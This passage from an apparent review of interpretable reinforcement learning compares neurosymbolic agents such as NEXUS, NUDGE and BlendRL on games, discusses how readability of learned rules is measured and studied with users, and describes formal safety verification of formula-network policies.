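NUDGE and BlendRL also do surprisingly well in Kangaroo. Their rules choose single joystick moves, yet both agents climb farther than any NEXUS variant, with or without threats. Emunds and colleagues attribute this to how much knowledge people put into those rules. That is a fair reason to prefer NEXUS where nobody wants to write such detailed rules, but shorter rules did not give the best play. BlendRL's very high Seaquest score without enemies is less reliable, since its standard deviation, 29,438, is larger than the average.

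Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights, is a broader test. NEXUS learned all five target skills, often faster than PQN, which concentrated on some of them. The researchers wrote the skill rewards for this game by hand and moved fighting ahead of eating and drinking in GPT-4o's list of priorities. When they removed the need to drink, all three variants did as well as before or better. In three simpler games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway), NEXUS did about as well as the baselines, but those games hardly need separate skills, since in Freeway, for example, "move up" is practically the same as pressing one button.

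All these agents rely on accurate information about objects. BlendRL performed considerably worse when Shindo and colleagues hid objects at random during testing, because an agent that misses a shark may leave the rules in control at the wrong moment. When Emunds and colleagues made detection fail 10 percent of the time and shifted positions slightly, every agent lost much of its score in Seaquest. Training NEXUS with the same errors removed most of its loss. In Kangaroo, the errors made little difference or helped, perhaps because they led the agents to explore more.

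### What remains readable in a mixture

Emunds and colleagues compare the length of the rules by counting the conditions a reader checks before reaching a decision. The average is 23.6 for NUDGE's Seaquest policy, and 3 and 2.5 for the two NEXUS variants with rules. These averages treat every outcome as equally likely and, as Emunds and colleagues acknowledge, leave out the networks. NUDGE's 46 conditions describe how to aim, dodge and move, while the four in NEXUS cover only when to start doing so.

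With the symbolic variant, an engineer can establish that low oxygen always activates the surfacing skill, and can see from the skill's reward what training encouraged it to do. But neither the rule nor the reward shows whether the submarine will go straight up, wait for a gap or run into a shark on the way. The surfacing skill may not avoid enemies well enough, since in the published list of rewards only the fighting skill has a penalty for losing a life. The engineer would have to test this.

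BlendRL divides control differently. Its rules are easiest to follow when nothing is happening, and the network takes over when an enemy is close, which is when a mistake can lose the player a life. For most values of β, both policies influence the action, so a reader can't attribute a move to either one. With NEXUS, the reader at least knows which skill is active at every step. NEXUS resembles the lane-change rules for driving in this respect, except that there an engineer can also read the formulas in an ordinary controller.

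Other methods from 2026 use rules only to help a network learn. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) takes rules from small grid worlds, such as "pick up the key if it has the same colour as the door", and uses them to train a DQN on larger ones. When the agent explores, it is more likely to try actions that match the rules. When it follows its own predictions, the method rescales them to favour those actions. Both effects are stronger the more the user trusts the rules, and they weaken as the agent explores less. The version of PPO that did well in the large DoorKey grids takes a similar approach. The rules in these methods can be incomplete or partly wrong, because the network can learn to depart from them. For the same reason, a reader can't rely on the rules to predict what the trained agent will do.

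## How readable the learned rules are

Most researchers measure readability by counting features such as the leaves of a tree or the conditions a reader checks before reaching a decision. These counts don't apply to every kind of policy, since a network has no leaves. They also may not reflect what people find easy to read. Ringer and Tokic, who counted leaves, write that controlled user studies are still needed to validate their measure.

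### Timing a program instead of a reader

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler and colleagues use two proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out by hand what a policy will do in a given state. The proxies are the time a computer takes to choose an action and the size of the policy's program in bytes, and both can be measured for any policy.

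Both measures depend on how the program is written. In an earlier paper from the same group, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) timed trees with 64 tests. A decision took 236 microseconds on average when the trees ran in a standard machine learning library, but 79 when they ran as plain Python if-else statements. The logic was the same, so the difference in speed has nothing to do with readability.

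The 2025 study therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python before measuring it. A library can compute a whole layer of a network in one fast call, whereas the unfolded program contains each multiplication separately. A small network for Lunar Lander, with eight inputs, two layers of 16 units and four outputs, requires 8×16 + 16×16 + 16×4 = 448 multiplications per decision. A balanced tree with 16 leaves contains 15 tests but uses only four per decision. Its running time therefore depends on its depth rather than its total size, a distinction that also mattered for the maze trees, while the length of the program reflects all 15 tests.

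Kohler and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies of 15 classes, including linear policies, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine features, and small networks. The more readable policies did not always earn lower returns. A small network did best on Lunar Lander and a tree did best on Pong, while no class solved Seaquest. On Lunar Lander, a small network can be more readable than a tree that tests one feature at a time, because such a tree usually has to be large to land the craft well, as in the earlier experiments.

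The measures don't account for meaning. If someone renamed "door ahead" to "x7" throughout a program, its running time would stay the same and its size would barely change, but a reader would no longer know what the rules were about.

### What people could do with the policies

User studies, like the timing measure, found that trees take less work to follow than networks. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), 15 people each received a tree, a rule list and a network for CartPole, and used each one to work out the action in five states. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable and interpretable. The researchers had simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier. Participants saw the full network afterwards and consistently said they would have given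 up on it. The paper reports times and ratings, but not how many answers were right.

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) measured how accurately 231 people online could predict the next actions of a simulated car on a highway. Participants watched clips of the car and made predictions, first in four clips without help and then with an explanation of the policy. Each person received one of four explanations: a decision tree, an if-else program with the same logic, a text, or a simpler text with indentation. In the second round, people with the tree answered about 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with either text.

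However, participants rated the simpler text as more useful than the tree. Those with little computing experience also made better predictions with the text than with the tree or the program. The tree and the program contain the same tests, so after unfolding they would have nearly the same running time and size. Yet participants found the program significantly harder to use, and one called it "functionally useless". Program-based measures can't detect such differences, which depend on the layout and the reader's background.

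The logical form of the rules seems to matter less than many researchers assume. *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) tested the common belief that DNF is especially easy to read. The researchers wrote the rules of agents for highway driving, emergency triage and a hand game in eight logically equivalent forms. Participants judged 60 situations, and some of the agents behaved senselessly so that common sense alone wouldn't give the right answers. DNF was not significantly easier than the other forms. Longer formulas were harder, which supports using size as a measure of readability. Negations of whole groups, such as "not both of", were also harder, and difficulty varied with the subject of the rules.

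Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong. Their own tree programs came first and NUDGE's logic rules second. These ratings are opinions, and the practitioners didn't have to predict a policy's actions. The researchers' edits to their programs are better evidence of readability. In Seaquest, the original program rarely brought divers to the surface, because the game's score mostly rewards shooting. They added one line that sends the submarine up when it has a diver, and the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. In Pong, one of the program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle. Replacing that with the height of the ball let the agent cope with an opponent that stands still, without retraining.

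### At most *k* features for each decision

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) proposes a definition of interpretability that requires neither timing nor volunteers. It applies to classifiers that answer yes or no based on true-or-false features. A set of features justifies a decision if their values guarantee it, whatever the values of the other features. A family of classifiers is interpretable if every decision of every classifier in it has a justification of at most *k* features, where *k* is the same for the whole family.

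Take a rule for braking:

```
brake: (car ahead AND gap short)
       OR (light red AND junction near)
```

When the rule's output is to brake, the two conditions of a true clause justify the decision. When its output is not to brake, at least one condition in each clause is false, so two facts are again enough, such as that the gap isn't short and the light isn't red. The rule therefore satisfies the definition with *k* = 2.

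If a third clause is added, "OR (pedestrian near AND crossing ahead)", the clauses are as short as before, but justifying a decision not to brake takes three facts, one to rule out each clause. The rule no longer satisfies the definition with *k* = 2. A more extreme case is an alarm that sounds if any of ten sensors is on. Each clause has only one condition, and one sensor that is on justifies the alarm, but justifying silence takes all ten. If the family includes such alarms with any number of sensors, no fixed *k* works for all of them.

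Cooper and colleagues prove that *k* features are always enough exactly when both the formula and its negation can be written in DNF with at most *k* conditions per clause. The negation of the original braking rule has four clauses:

```
do not brake: (NOT car ahead AND NOT light red)
              OR (NOT car ahead AND NOT junction near)
              OR (NOT gap short AND NOT light red)
              OR (NOT gap short AND NOT junction near)
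```

They also prove that a classifier of this kind never needs more than k^k clauses, which is 4 when k is 2, 27 when k is 3, and 3,125 when k is 5. With 3,125 clauses, a person could easily check any single decision but still be unable to read the whole formula.

A decision tree of depth *k* always qualifies, because the tests on a path, at most *k* of them, justify the decision at its end. Some formulas qualify even though they need a deeper tree. In a majority vote among five features, three that agree settle the result, but a tree may have to test all five. On 11 classification datasets, a new family of formulas that satisfies the definition was about as accurate overall as trees of the same *k*, although results on individual datasets differed widely in both directions.

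Under this definition, it also helps if a policy has one formula per action and exactly one of them is true in every state. The clause that makes "toggle" true then also explains why the agent didn't go forward, so the policy meets the definition if every clause has at most *k* conditions. If the formulas can all be false at once, a reader may have to rule out every clause of the forward formula, as with the alarm, to learn why the agent didn't go forward.

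### When short rules are still hard to understand

A justification with three features explains little if nobody knows what the features mean. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to trace the decisions of a tree for Ms. Pac-Man. The tree tests numbers computed by a network, for example "F13 ≤ 0.81", and a person can follow such a test correctly without learning anything about ghosts or dots. A language model's explanation of one decision doesn't help either. According to it, the agent chose action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and F7 and F11 were below theirs.

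The study is also hard to assess because Qian and colleagues give the results only as charts. Their questions list values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree first tests feature 13 against 0.81, so it is unclear which tree the participants saw. In Lunar Lander, where the features are physical quantities, the same method produces much clearer tests. For example, one path fires the main engine if the craft is falling fast enough and its rotation is below a limit.

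Tests that combine familiar features can still be obscure. Kohler and colleagues distilled an expert's schedule for fertilizing maize into a program that takes exactly the same actions. The schedule applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertilizer on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. But the program first tests whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and another test subtracts the plants' biomass from the nitrogen value. Few readers would work out the three dates from these tests.

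Probabilities create a different problem, because each added clause can double the number of lines in the stochastic programs that Baugh and colleagues extract from neural DNF-MT. The Blackjack program has 201 lines, but the game has only about 280 situations in which the player must decide. A table of probabilities would be hardly longer, and the reader could use it without evaluating any clauses.

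A reader who understands every rule may still not foresee what the agent will do over an episode. Simulatability concerns one decision at a time, a limitation that *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* discusses. To follow an episode of 200 steps with a policy that uses ten tests per decision, a person would have to run 2,000 tests and also predict how the environment responds to each action. Someone has to trace several moves in a row to see problems such as the endless loop in the eleven-cell corridor.

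### Checking safety without reading the rules

A computer can check far more episodes than a person can, and logical policies can make its checks faster. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary networks with formula networks, whose hidden units are "and" and "or" formulas over true-or-false inputs. Each action's score is a weighted sum of these formulas, and the agent takes the available action with the highest score.

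The 26 tasks include stacking blocks and driving a truck along a road with icy stretches. Some have more than 10^44 states, too many for a program to examine one by one. The verifier instead groups states that satisfy the same predicates, then looks for a path from a starting group to one that contains a failure. The grouped version allows every move the policy could make, and possibly some it couldn't, so if there is no path to failure, the policy is safe. If there is a path, the verifier divides the groups more finely until it proves the policy safe or finds a real failure.

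The formula networks learned by imitating ordinary networks. Some copied only the chosen action, and others copied the scores of all the actions. The table shows how well the policies performed and how many of them the verifier could settle within 24 hours:

| Policy | Runs reaching the goal | Runs ending in failure | Proved safe | Proved unsafe | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 83% | 6% | 4 | 1 | 21 |
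| Formula network, copying actions | 82% | 5% | 1 | 11 | 14 |
| Formula network, copying scores | 57% | 12% | 4 | 12 | 10 |

The verifier settled 5 ordinary networks, compared with 12 and 16 formula networks. It was often at least ten times faster on the formula networks. The two largest improvements were from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds (over six hours) to 43. Both of these formula networks copied scores, and the verifier proved both safe.

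The comparison favours the formula networks somewhat. For each task, Putrich and colleagues trained several formula networks with different settings and chose among them mainly by the verification result, but they had only one ordinary network. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe", which is often easy to show without a verifier. Of the 21 ordinary networks whose verification ran out of time, 18 failed in simple test runs. Faster verification is most valuable for safe policies, because test runs can't prove that a failure will never happen. A "safe" verdict means only that the agent avoids failure, so a truck that drives back and forth forever would pass.

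The formulas that copied actions had 6 conditions on average when the predicates came from the task's own description, such as "x ≤ 5" or "x = y + 1", and 47 when every possible value of every variable had its own predicate. With the shorter formulas, the verifier ran out of time on 14 policies instead of 19 among those that copied actions, and on 10 instead of 21 among those that copied scores. The networks still had layers of 128 to 512 formulas, so a person would find them hard to read even when the verifier took less than a minute.
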